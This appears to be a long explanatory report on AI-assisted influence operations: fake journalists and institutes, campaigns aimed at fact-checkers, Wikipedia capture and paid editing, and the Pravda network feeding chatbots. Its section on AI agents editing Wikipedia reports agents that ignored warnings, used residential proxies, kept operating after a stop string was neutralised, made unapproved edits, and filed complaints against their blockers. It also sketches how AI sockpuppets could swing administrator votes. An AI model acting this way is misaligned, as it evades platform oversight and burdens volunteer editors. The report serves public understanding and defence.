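OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Iranian operation with the seven invented journalists "Bogus Bylines". Its operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles about the war between the United States and Iran, draft pitches to editors, and write batches of comments in English and Persian. The comments got few likes, views or replies, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, but one outlet that ran the articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. OpenAI put the articles at level 4 of the Breakout Scale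 and the comments at level 2, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

Two smaller operations had similar results. One was the network that defended Rudnev. OpenAI calls it "Trolling Stone" because it also attacked the Argentinian edition of Rolling Stone. The other, "No Bell", used a ChatGPT account that was probably in Russia to write about African politics, usually praising Russia and criticising Ukraine, Britain and the United States. One article proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize, and the user hoped this would antagonise Donald Trump's team.

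| Operation | Planted articles | Social media |
|---|---|---|
| Bogus Bylines | Almost 100, in about a dozen outlets | Comments with few likes, views or replies |
| No Bell | 53 under one invented name, many on African news sites | One Facebook page with about 3,000 followers and three with almost none |
| Trolling Stone | A few, on regional Argentinian sites | Pages with a few hundred followers and fewer than ten reactions to a typical post |

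OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years. Bot Mutiny reports that operations that got material into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. Exceptions include a Russian network with a large Telegram channel, which had its own audience and so had less need of a news outlet's readers.

### What the comparison leaves out

The ratings add little to the comparison, since any article in the mainstream media counts as level 4 however few people read it. The low engagement with the comments is better evidence, but it can't be compared with engagement with the articles, because investigators counted likes and replies for the comments and only publications for the articles.

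The outlets also vary widely in size. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI described the Iranian operation's outlets as small to medium and focused on international affairs and the Middle East. The count of almost 100 articles includes syndicated ones, which other sites republish, sometimes without an editor looking at them again. It averages six or seven articles a month over the 15 months between the first known article and the last.

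Nobody has published figures for how many people read any of these articles, and follower counts are a poor substitute because a large following can produce a small readership. For example, if 5% of an outlet's 2 million Facebook followers saw a post linking to an article and 1% of those opened it, the article would get 1,000 readers from Facebook. These percentages are invented for illustration. Even 1,000 readers would be far more than most of the operation's comments seem to have had.

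Changes in readers' opinions are even harder to measure. Unlike the paid participants in Hackenburg's experiments, these readers chose the subject, and someone who opens an article about Iran on a site about the Middle East may already have a firm view. The comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that a planted article is more likely than a fake account's comment to reach real readers.

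A planted article can also be useful to an operation even if hardly anybody reads it. In June 2025 Rolling Stone Argentina described Rudnev as an "extravagant guru". On 26 October a Russian-speaking member of the Trolling Stone network used ChatGPT to edit an apparent refutation, and the next day it appeared on several news sites under the name of a seemingly Spanish-speaking journalist. Fake accounts then cited it in comments under the magazine's posts about music. Anyone who saw those comments could conclude, without opening the link, that the press was divided over Rudnev. OpenAI does not report any change in the magazine's coverage.

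### How invented writers got published

Many of the No Bell articles carried the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen who worked at the "International Centre for Political and Strategic Studies". OpenAI searched the university's library and Norway's national research database and found no trace of him. His supposed photograph also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. South Africa's Sunday Independent nevertheless published his work with a biography that mentioned the doctorate.

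An editor could have searched the library catalogue in a few minutes. The editors probably had little reason to, since a free commentary article from a well-qualified stranger fills a page. Each publication makes the next one easier, because an editor who looks up the writer's name finds a list of earlier articles. When OpenAI looked for Godsin, those 53 articles were the only credible evidence that he existed.

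Some outlets seem to have edited the articles very lightly. The No Bell user sometimes told ChatGPT to avoid em dashes, which many readers associate with AI, and to write like a human journalist. In one case somebody removed the dashes afterwards and left a garbled sentence, which a Ghanaian news site published. A careful editor would have corrected the sentence even without suspecting the author.

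The Iranian personas had weaknesses too. "Ervin B. Hoskins" called himself an American freelance writer, but X's transparency page showed that his account was connected through an Android app for West Asia, and Instagram's listed his account as based in Iran. Such clues help only if an editor checks a contributor's social media accounts, and an operator can hide some of the clues.

Other placements involved no editorial decision. Hoskins posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can sign up and publish without staff reviewing the post first. The section's rules forbid pretending to be someone else, but the posts were still up when NPR reported on them in October 2026. The Middle East Monitor in Britain is a better test of editors. NBC News, cited by NPR, counted at least 21 articles there by four of the invented writers, which would be about a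 fifth of the operation's known output. The outlet has since removed their author pages.

An operator can also pay to have articles published. OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) describes accounts, probably Chinese, that generated Spanish-language articles which appeared on Latin American news sites. Some of the sites linked the named author to a Chinese company, Jilin Yousen Culture Communication. If the company paid for publication, the placements show that it had money to spend but aren't evidence about the editors' judgement.

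Nobody outside these operations knows how many pitches failed. The Iranian writers got almost 100 articles published, but they might have sent 120, in which case editors hardly resisted, or 2,000, in which case editors rejected about 95% of them. The published articles would look the same either way. AI makes the second result almost as useful to the operator as the first, because producing another pitch takes so little effort.

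### The International Burke Institute

A false institute takes more work to create than an invented writer, who needs only a name, a photograph and a biography, but it can lend authority to many writers and claims at once. The International Burke Institute, which claims to be based in Israel, used several techniques that reinforce one another.

The first method was to borrow names. By July 2026 the institute's website listed well-known thinkers such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. According to Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, it also listed at least three current and former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had not heard of the institute. Brandt, who works at the council and once directed the American government's centre on foreign influence, adds that the site named UNICEF as a partner, which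 UNICEF denied.

OpenAI also checked 36 articles linked to the site's listed experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Some carried the wrong author's name. A study of migration policy by three researchers, including Kate Hooper, appeared under the name and photograph of Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry. The similar surnames suggest a careless search for a matching expert, though OpenAI does not say how the mistake arose. Copying has an advantage over inventing because a visitor who reads the article finds competent research. Only someone who searches for the text elsewhere or knows the supposed author will notice the problem.

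Alongside this genuine work, the institute published its own "sovereignty index", which presented Russia favourably. An index turns a political opinion into a number that a journalist can quote without reading the method behind it. This one was subtler than one might expect. One report gave the United States the highest score in the world, then argued that Donald Trump had surrendered some of that sovereignty on a visit to Beijing. Other reports used the idea of sovereignty to attack France, Germany and the European Union.

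The operators also tried to create confirmation outside their own website. Meta, which removed related accounts from Facebook and Instagram, found that the operators had tried to post fabricated papers by fictitious authors on real academic research-sharing platforms. Somebody who searched for one of those authors could then find a paper on a respected site and take it as independent evidence. Users upload the documents on these platforms, so a paper can appear there without approval from an editor or referee.

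ChatGPT played a small part in the campaign. The operators used it to write social media posts promoting the institute and replies to real Substack writers, and to make logos for a dozen Telegram channels. OpenAI's models did not produce the articles or the country reports. Some of the text looks machine-translated from a Slavic language. One passage mentions Germany's "Svetofor coalition", which leaves the word for "traffic light" untranslated. Other companies' AI may have done more. Brandt reports that the campaign often used AI-generated personas, profile photographs and videos of people speaking to the camera.

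The institute disputes the accusations in an unsigned statement, which does not address UNICEF's denial. The institute's relationship to the Russian ChatGPT users is not fully clear. A few real people in Israel may have represented it at conferences and in article submissions, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators.

The borrowed authority appears to have achieved little so far. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of level 3 because its posts got few views and its official accounts had few subscribers. The Telegram channels did better, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. No public report shows an editor or official relying on the sovereignty index. Godsin had more success with editors, despite a much simpler false identity. The comparison is uneven, though, because the institute's site was only 18 months old when OpenAI exposed it and may, as OpenAI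 suspects, have been in preparation for later use.

### Real researchers with a hidden employer

The Social Research Center in Latin America had original research, which the Burke Institute mostly lacked. It described itself as a platform for studying the Indian diaspora in the region and relations between India and Latin American countries. Russian operators seem to have controlled it through an invented person named "Mia Clark", after whom OpenAI named the operation "Dark Clark".

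The centre recruited local people to interview experts and write reports. OpenAI concluded that these employees did not know they were working for a Russian group, and The Straits Times quotes the company's view that this was the most complex front identity it had disrupted. Such an institute is very hard for an editor or interviewee to recognise as false. The researcher who phones is a real local person who believes in the work and can answer questions about it honestly, so checking the researcher's identity would only increase the editor's confidence.

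The method is older than generative AI. According to NPR, OpenAI compared the campaign to a 2020 operation that posed as an independent news outlet and had links to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that tried to influence the 2016 American election. Antoniuk reports evidence connecting Dark Clark to a group known as Politology or La Compañía, reportedly a successor to the influence operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the agency's late backer. OpenAI did not attribute the campaign to a specific group.

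Dark Clark's operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unidentified superior. They also used it to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. The following table shows the division of labour in the three operations with false journalists or institutes for which OpenAI gives the most detail.

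| Operation | Made or edited with ChatGPT | Apparently made without it |
|---|---|---|
| Bogus Bylines | Polished articles, pitches to editors, comments, internal reports | First drafts of at least some articles |
| Burke Institute | Promotional posts, replies on Substack, channel logos | Copied articles, country reports |
| Dark Clark | Internal reports, some forged leaks and audio scripts | Most of the centre's research, by local staff |

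OpenAI can see what its own models produced, but material made without ChatGPT may still have been made with another company's AI. The No Bell user, for instance, also worked with Google's Gemini. Even so, human labour and copying did much to make these fronts believable. Nimmo described a similar mixture two years earlier, when he told Michigan Public (2024) that the operations OpenAI had disrupted were combining AI with human writing rather than switching from one to the other.

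### A school event in Lima

Dark Clark is the first operation that OpenAI has placed at level 5 of the Breakout Scale, where celebrities or leading politicians repeat the message. The rating comes from an incident that did not involve the research centre. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they used a fake email address to pose as the education authority for Lima, Peru, and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader of the Second World War era. Many Poles revile Bandera because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.

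The Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one such event took place. A Polish outlet covered the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera.

If the operators' account is true, they deceived a school and left the journalists to report a real event. A reporter who phoned the school would have heard that the children had learned about Bandera. To discover the deception, the reporter would have had to ask who told the school to hold the event, then check the instruction with the education authority. Ordinary fact-checking mostly tests whether something happened, so it offers less protection when an operation has caused the event.

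The operators' account may be unreliable, however. OpenAI knows about the forged email because the operators used ChatGPT to report on it, and Bot Mutiny quotes the company's warning that it cannot accept their claims of impact at face value. They took credit for other events they had nothing to do with. The press coverage and the politician's response are public, but they do not show that the email caused the event. A copy of the message from the school's inbox would be much better evidence. A far-right Polish politician also probably needed little persuading to criticise Bandera's admirers.

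Similar doubts apply to much of what is known about these operations. Staff and contractors have reason to exaggerate in reports to the people who pay them, and outsiders see only what OpenAI chooses to publish from those reports. An operation's publicity has misled OpenAI before. The company based an earlier rating of the Russian operation Stop News partly on partnerships with media outlets that it later judged to be probably fictional. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in showing that it catches abuse and that its models made only a modest difference.

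Other sources support some of the findings. NBC News counted the articles in the Middle East Monitor, experts listed by the Burke Institute have said they did not know the organization, and Meta removed accounts connected with both the Burke Institute and No Bell. This evidence confirms the deception but does not show how much it influenced anyone.

### Operation Overload

Editors decide what to publish partly by asking whether it seems true, while fact-checkers choose claims that seem false and worth correcting. An operator can therefore get fact-checkers' attention with material that looks false. Operation Overload, also known as Matryoshka or Storm-1679, has done this since 2023 by sending fact-checkers its own fakes and asking them to investigate.

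For *Operation Overload* (2024), CheckFirst, a Finnish company that investigates online manipulation, studied material that more than 20 fact-checking organisations had received. The operators first made a fake, such as a photograph of graffiti that nobody had painted or a video with a real broadcaster's logo. They posted it on Telegram, X and websites they controlled. Then they emailed newsrooms links to several of these copies and asked them to check the claim.

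The copies were meant to make the rumour look widespread to fact-checkers, who have to decide whether a rumour has spread far enough to need correcting. A search would find this one in several places, and it took time to discover that the same operators were behind all of them. CheckFirst calls the technique "content amalgamation".

By June 2024 the operators had targeted more than 800 organisations with nearly 2,400 tweets and more than 200 emails. The fakes were mostly about France, Germany, Italy and Ukraine, and often coincided with major events such as the Paris Olympics. CheckFirst found more than 250 fact-checks and other articles that mentioned the fakes, and concluded that the operation had achieved its goals in its first months.

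The operators could gain in two ways. Fact-checkers who spent time on the fakes had less time for other claims, and a published correction introduced the claim to readers who would never have seen it on an obscure Telegram channel. The 250 articles are good evidence of the first effect but weaker evidence of the second, because every reader also learned that the claim was false. The figures do not give a success rate, since fact-checkers may have found some of the fakes without prompting and several organisations may have covered the same one.

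AI became more prominent as the operation continued. The third report in CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* series, produced with the research organisation Reset Tech, covers September 2024 into 2025. It records more than 700 emails and nearly 600 different fakes, many of them AI-generated or deceptively edited. The operators used the identities of more than 180 people and institutions and imitated the voices of journalists and public figures. They had also expanded to Bluesky and TikTok.

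The number of recorded emails had more than tripled since the first report. Cheaper production may explain part of the increase, but the recipients had also learned how to spot the emails and where to report them, so they probably reported a larger share. CheckFirst does not separate fakes made with AI from those made with ordinary editing software, so AI's contribution is hard to estimate.

### Why some fact-checkers stopped responding

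In SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE*, fact-checkers in Croatia, Montenegro and Serbia say that the campaign kept emailing them but had much less effect on their work. Jordi Ilić of the Croatian organisation Faktograf recalls that the first few emails looked like genuine enquiries. Suspicion grew when odd attachments and links to Telegram groups began to arrive.

The emails soon became easy to recognise. They were always in English, even when sent to newsrooms in the Balkans, and were full of links, photographs and words such as "scandal", "shock" and "breaking news". Vesna Radojević of Serbia's Raskrikavanje called them "a pretty stereotypical bot job". Fact-checkers shared examples with one another and with CheckFirst, so organisations that had never received one could learn to ignore them.

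This is testimony from three newsrooms, with no count of the hours they lost before and after the defence. It is still plausible, because the defence was simple and took little effort. Fact-checkers routinely tell others in their network how to spot the next fake, while a voter who sees one on X has no reason to tell other voters. This gives a small community an advantage over the general public.

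The defence also depended on the operators' laziness. AI could easily write a calm email in Serbian about a local politician, with one link and no exclamation marks, and word it differently for each newsroom. Fact-checkers would then lose most of the clues they described. Radojević was worried that people who had received harmless links for months would eventually click on one that installed spyware.

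The operators seem to have made little effort to adapt. Before the German state and municipal elections of September 2026, ISD's *An old dog with no new tricks* (2026) identified 269 of their posts in 21 days. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and online manipulation, found recycled stories and formats, little local adaptation and basic production errors. Some of the engagement looked artificial. ISD had already called the operation's influence "underwhelming" in the title of a 2025 study.

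Between 30 June and 28 August, the campaign used 141 different videos about the elections, according to *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Meyer, 2026). The videos carried the logos of established media and falsely accused 53 politicians of murder, corruption, addiction and other misconduct. Earlier research by Clemson University and Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency suggests a link to two Russian companies, the Social Design Agency and Struktura, which run influence campaigns for the Russian president's administration. The evidence is circumstantial and includes similar tactics, shared distribution networks and a Telegram channel named in a leaked presentation.

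ISD judged that the German posts had limited direct reach unless the media or others amplified them, which makes it hard for journalists to decide whether to cover them. The group Antibot4Navalny gave its data on the campaign to German news organisations, which reported on it extensively, and Germany's domestic intelligence agency issued a warning. That coverage may have reached more people than the videos did. CheckFirst advises journalists to be wary of reporting on isolated fakes and to explain the campaign behind any they mention. Debunking one video publicises its claim and doesn't address the others, but a story about how the campaign works can prepare readers for all 141.

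## Can Wikipedia be changed through its small core of editors?

A small group of editors can control a minor language edition of Wikipedia for years. One group did this to Croatian Wikipedia from at least 2011 to 2020, without AI. There is no public case of anyone taking over the English edition, where outsiders have had more success with quiet changes to single articles.

Planting a sentence on Wikipedia also differs from planting an article in a newspaper, where an editor decides in private and the article usually stays up. Almost anyone can add a sentence to Wikipedia, almost anyone else can remove it, and the site keeps a public record of both. A change therefore has to survive everyone who might object to it, not just one editor.

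### Who decides what stays

All Wikipedia editions share a few principles, including neutrality and a rule that readers must be able to check claims against reliable sources. Each article has a discussion page where editors argue about how to apply these principles. Their choice of which sources to accept as reliable strongly affects what stays in an article, since any editor can delete a claim that lacks a reliable source.

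Administrators are volunteers who can delete pages, protect them from changes and block accounts. The English edition had 411 active administrators in April 2026, a record low, according to *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026). A few editors have further powers. Bureaucrats appoint administrators, and checkusers can see technical data, such as internet addresses, that may reveal one person behind several accounts. Under Wikipedia's banning policy, the English edition's editors can ban someone by consensus. Its Arbitration Committee, which settles serious disputes, and the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the site, can also ban people.

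Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, and each writes most of its own rules and chooses its own administrators. A group that would lose an argument on the English edition may win it on one with far fewer editors. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) gives figures for four editions in closely related languages. The editor and device figures are monthly averages since 2016, and the last column shows their ratio.

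| Edition | Articles | Active editors | Readers' devices | Devices per editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | 4 million | About 13,000 |
| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | 4 million | About 22,000 |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | 1 million | About 23,000 |
| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | 2 million | About 50,000 |

Nationalists had more to gain from the Croatian and Serbian editions than from the Serbo-Croatian one, although the Serbo-Croatian edition would be the best target by readers per editor alone. The Croatian and Serbian editions had large audiences that identified with a nation. Editors told Kharazian and colleagues that hardly anyone looks for the Serbo-Croatian edition, and that it attracts people who are tired of nationalist disputes.

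### How a few administrators controlled Croatian Wikipedia

The founders of Croatian Wikipedia became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators took over. For a time, one of them was almost the only active bureaucrat, so newcomers could gain higher positions only through personal connections. Another set up private channels on Discord and Telegram, where the group agreed on a position before presenting it on the site as the general view. He also installed friendly administrators and two checkusers.

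Controlling the checkusers protected the group because it was using sockpuppets, which checkusers would normally expose. Smallbones (2021), in *Croatian Wikipedia*, identifies the leader as Kubura, an administrator who, according to another editor, had an "army of socks". The Record reports that Kubura used them to manipulate discussions and elections. The methods reinforced one another because fake voters could help elect friendly administrators, who blocked critics and so left fewer real voters to outnumber.

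The edition had no written policy on when administrators could block someone. Administrators blocked one editor for pointing out the site's far-right bias, citing a rule against hate speech. Another editor, who wrote about subjects such as gay rights, told Kharazian and colleagues that administrators watched for edits on these subjects and repeatedly deleted them over details of language or style. Many people stopped contributing.

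The group used its control to distort history. At Jasenovac, the fascist Ustasha regime ran one of the largest concentration camps in Europe during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp, but from 2017 to 2020 the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp". It also gave Holocaust deniers' death tolls the same weight as those of historians. A rule requiring reliable sources offers little protection when the people distorting an article also decide which sources are reliable.

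They continued for years after being exposed. Editors had complained since about 2007 and the press since 2010. In September 2013 a national newspaper put the story on its front page, and Croatia's education minister urged pupils to avoid the site. Editors from other parts of Wikipedia opened a formal discussion that year, but it did not solve the problem. The accused were the people with the power to act locally, and the Foundation rarely intervenes in how an edition governs itself. Volunteers agreed to ban Kubura from all Wikimedia sites in November 2020, and new administrators took over.

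In 2021 the Foundation published an assessment by an anonymous outside expert, who called the case "project capture" and warned that the banned administrators might return under new names. The expert recommended that the related editions select administrators together and consider merging. Recovery was slow, and in 2022 one new administrator told Kharazian and colleagues that removing vandalism left too little time to write the rules the edition still lacked.

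### Why the Serbian edition held out

Serbian Wikipedia had a similar audience to Croatian Wikipedia and similar disputes over the Yugoslav wars, yet no group seized control of it in those years. To find out why, Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people in 2022. Five worked mainly on the Croatian edition and four on the Serbian, while the others worked across editions or on the English one. The researchers coded the transcripts line by line and built an explanation from the recurring themes.

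Researchers concluded that the Croatian and Serbian editions of Wikipedia were both attractive targets, but that the Serbian one was more open and had more formal rules. One of the Serbian edition's founders recalled making anyone who edited for a month an administrator and anyone who stayed for two months a bureaucrat. This created a politically mixed leadership that no faction dominated. The edition also wrote rules for removing administrators and required voters in administrator elections to have an account at least three months old and a minimum number of recent edits. The Croatian edition's page about administrators still had no removal procedure in June 2021. Serbia's local Wikimedia organisation also helped by doing public work that drew outside attention to the Serbian site.

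The explanation is plausible, but it relies on memories going back as far as 2004, and the Serbian editors had reason to describe their own edition favourably. None of the researchers spoke the language fluently, so they interviewed editors in English. The Signpost (2024), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, points out that the study covers only one captured edition.

On 30 March 2026 the Foundation banned at least six Serbian administrators and very active editors from all its projects, a large loss for an edition that Bluerasberry and colleagues say has ten active administrators. The Foundation gave no public reasons. Outside media mostly treated the bans as a move against nationalists, but an experienced editor told the Signpost's writers that the six included opponents of the Serbian government and did not seem to be connected. Kharazian and colleagues had acknowledged nationalist bias on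 the Serbian edition and argued only that no group had seized its governance. The bans cast doubt on that argument only if the six were working together.

The Serbian founder's generosity would also be riskier now, because an AI agent could make a month of sensible edits from several accounts at once. Formal voting rules and the power to remove administrators would have to provide more of the protection.

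An outside group can take over a Wikipedia edition through existing editors instead of new accounts. In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation banned seven users of Chinese Wikipedia, removed the administrator rights of twelve and warned another twelve, according to The Signpost (2021). A Foundation official quoted by Hong Kong Free Press (2021) was worried about outside groups exploiting editors who were already trusted, possibly through extortion or persecution. The mainland Chinese user group involved called the bans an attack. An operator who can threaten an administrator does not need to spend years training a replacement, with or without AI.

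### Paid edits arranged by a public relations firm

On a large edition of Wikipedia, an outsider usually works on one article at a time. In January 2026 Claire Wilmot of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ), a British newsroom, reported that the London firm Portland Communications had used a contractor to secretly edit its clients' articles over about a decade. Wikipedia's terms require paid editors to disclose who is paying them. TBIJ's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* quotes a former employee: "The question was how we could keep doing it without getting caught."

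The Bureau linked the work to 26 sockpuppets run by one person. The Jerusalem Post reports that the alleged beneficiaries included Qatar, which hired Portland in 2013, after its selection as host of the 2022 World Cup drew attention to its human rights record. Another alleged beneficiary was AGRA, an African farming initiative backed by the Gates Foundation. According to U.S. Right to Know's *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism*, the consultants removed criticism and independent evaluations from AGRA's article. Wikipedia's editors banned the network on suspicion of paid editing and reversed the AGRA changes.

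Portland told The Guardian that its policy is to strictly follow every social media platform's rules, which does not address whether it paid a contractor.

Removing a true criticism leaves no false statement for a fact-checker to find. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argues in the lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026) that small edits "punch above their weight" because people hardly notice them. This fits the title Wilmot gave a later newsletter, *To put it simply, it's hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia*. The experiments with chemists and judges suggest that wording that survives on Wikipedia can end up in other people's writing.

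The public record eventually provided evidence against the operators. Wilmot told Mantzarlis (2026), in *How to investigate potential sockpuppets and manipulation on Wikipedia*, that it supplied a "huge body of evidence" to corroborate what her sources said. Mantzarlis also reports that Wikipedia has identified almost 28,000 people or teams running deceptive groups of accounts. This count includes only those caught, so it doesn't measure what share escapes detection.

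### Chatbots as a second audience

An edit can now influence people who never open Wikipedia. The marketing technology company BrightEdge found that AI tools cited Wikipedia for 52% of common factual queries, according to MediaPost's *Wikipedia Secures AI Deals With Amazon, Meta, Microsoft As Human Traffic Declines*. Human traffic to the site fell by about 8% in 2025. The Wikimedia Foundation sells AI companies fast access to Wikipedia's articles, so edits may reach some chatbots quickly.

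How long a bad Wikipedia edit affects a chatbot depends on how the chatbot uses the article. If it looks up the article when someone asks a question, it will get the corrected version once editors fix the mistake. If a developer copied the article for training before the correction, the mistake may remain in the model, although one sentence among billions will usually have little effect.

Wikipedia's influence on chatbots also depends on decisions its editors don't control. Lawfare describes how one company's unannounced product change can sharply reduce how much a chatbot's answers rely on Reddit. A similar change could make years of work on Wikipedia much less valuable to an operator.

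### The Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of several hundred websites that repost material from Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and CheckFirst link it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea, in *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025). They have counted more than 3.7 million articles in the network.

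DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that the same two organisations found that Wikipedia articles, chatbots and the user-written notes that correct posts on X often cite the network. The Wikipedia links do not by themselves show that Russian operators added them, because a well-meaning editor could mistake one of the network's sites for a newspaper or use it to source a quotation from a Russian official. A Wikipedia citation makes the site look more credible regardless of who added it.

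Estimates of the effect on chatbots vary. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. According to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, all ten repeated false claims, and 56 of the 450 answers, or 12%, linked directly to the network's false stories. However, only a third of the prompts were innocent questions, and the rest were leading or malicious. ISD notes that some studies found top models repeating the network's claims as often as 33% of the time, while its own study found that popular chatbots rarely cited the network's links. These results are compatible because a chatbot can repeat a claim without linking to the site that spread it.

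There are two explanations for the repetition. One, from the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, is that the network publishes so much partly to influence language models. The other is that chatbots use these sites when nobody more reliable has written about a claim. An obscure false claim about a Ukrainian official may appear on dozens of Pravda pages and nowhere else, so a chatbot that searches for it finds only those pages.

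If the network has changed the models themselves, they should repeat its claims even with web search turned off and on subjects with plenty of good sources. If the problem is missing sources, the errors should be concentrated on obscure claims and mostly disappear once a reputable outlet covers them. The percentages above do not show which explanation is right, and both may be partly right, since flooding should work best where other sources are scarce. A good Wikipedia article can fill a gap in sources, which makes the weaker language editions more important than their readership suggests.

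### Russian plans for rival encyclopedias

An operator can also avoid Wikipedia's editors by copying the encyclopedia. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, one of the Russian companies that researchers have tentatively linked to Operation Overload. The files include plans for Wikipedia-style sites, media outlets and fake think tanks intended to influence search engines and chatbots.

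One proposal dated 14 April 2026 was for a clone of Wikipedia aimed at Armenia, which was to hold an election on 7 June. The operators would track which pages drew the most readers and insert their own material there, including invented crimes by a leading politician. They hoped to reach 5,000 visitors a day within three months. Counted from the date of the proposal, that deadline fell five weeks after the vote. A plan for Germany reported 200,000 pages already created and set targets of editing 100 articles and "training" six AI platforms a month.

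The files appear genuine. Baker and Bengani used historical internet records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the leaked screenshots existed, and European officials and researchers also considered the documents authentic. There is much more doubt about whether the plans succeeded. The reporters found three Armenian sites with pages copied from Wikipedia, but the hosting provider suspended them on 9 June. The prime minister whom Russian operators had targeted with false stories won decisively. The reporting contains no evidence that the German pages influenced any chatbot.

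Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, doubts that such copies can last without enough editors to keep them up to date. AI could do this updating, but Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, seemed to stop updating its articles in April 2026, according to Lawfare. Katerina Sedova, a former State Department official, is more worried about chatbots in smaller languages, because AI companies may have too few staff who can recognise manipulative sources in those languages.

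### AI agents that have edited Wikipedia

The best-documented AI editor was not part of an influence operation. In March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist wrote articles on subjects such as AI safety and long-term forecasting. According to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026), the account belonged to the chief technology officer of Covexent. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing style, and the agent admitted to being an AI when they raised the issue.

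According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, one editor then posted a string of characters designed to make Claude, the underlying model, stop responding, and another blocked the account. Blocked users can usually still write on their own discussion page, and the agent replied there at length when an editor asked about its purpose. The stop string no longer worked, apparently because the operator had changed the code. The agent then drafted a complaint that cited Wikipedia's rules on civility, harassment and personal attacks. The complaint failed. But Croatian Wikipedia's administrators had also used rules against their critics, and an AI can write such complaints without getting tired.

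On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It edited a range of articles, ignored warnings and used residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. Administrators blocked it too. An agent that wrote better and didn't announce itself might have lasted longer, and nobody knows how many go undetected. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang et al., 2026) estimates that language models have affected articles in some categories by about 1%, but that figure includes the work of honest editors who use a chatbot to improve their prose.

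In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation announced that agents it believes OpenAI operated had made unapproved edits to its sites. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), general readers could not see the edited pages, and almost all of the edits were tests. Some apparently tried to use a citation tool to fetch data from other websites. The edits were not attempts to change what readers learn from Wikipedia, but the Foundation complained that volunteers and security staff have to find and undo such activity, in a statement quoted in Greig's *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026).

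### Which steps of infiltration AI shortens

AI can do most of the routine work of building up an account, such as correcting grammar, adding references and translating articles. It can also give each of twenty accounts its own interests and style, and keep arguing after other editors have stopped. This persistence may be a greater advantage than good prose, because long discussions favour the most patient participants.

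Small editions of Wikipedia are more exposed because it takes fewer fake accounts to swing a vote. In a hypothetical election, suppose that 30 genuine editors split evenly over a candidate for administrator, who needs two-thirds of the vote. Fifteen sockpuppets would be enough to elect the candidate, with 30 votes out of 45. If each account made ten edits a week for three months to qualify, the operator would need about 1,950 edits. At ten minutes each, these would take a person 325 hours, but an AI could make them with little supervision. With 3,000 genuine voters split the same way, the operator would need 1,500 accounts.

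AI does not shorten the three months, and positions such as checkuser usually take far longer to earn. It only makes waiting less work, because an operator can maintain accounts on many editions and use whichever ones gain influence. In a small community, where active editors may know one another from meetings, an account that never appears in person or on a call may find it harder to gain trust.

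AI cannot erase an account's public history. Accounts that have spent three years on unrelated subjects will look suspicious if they suddenly vote together, and an investigator can review all their earlier edits. An operator can reduce that risk by having the accounts disagree on minor questions. The edit history helps only if somebody outside the group has the power to act on it, and on Croatian Wikipedia that took until 2020.

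## How can peer review be manipulated?

The most reliable way to manipulate peer review is to have a friendly editor. In the best-documented cases, editors let fraudulent papers through without any help from AI. Many reviewers now ask a chatbot to assess papers for them, so authors can also manipulate a review by wording the paper to influence the chatbot.

### Who decides on a paper

One journal editor usually handles each submission, picks two or three specialists to review it, and decides after reading their reports. An author therefore needs the support of three or four people at most. A dishonest editor can reduce that to one by choosing lenient reviewers or ignoring critical ones.

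Much of the research on AI in peer review concerns large AI conferences. At ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, about four reviewers score each paper. A senior researcher called an area chair then weighs the reviews, the authors' reply, the discussion and their own view of the paper. ICLR reports that 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews for its 2026 conference, which accepted 27.4% of submissions.

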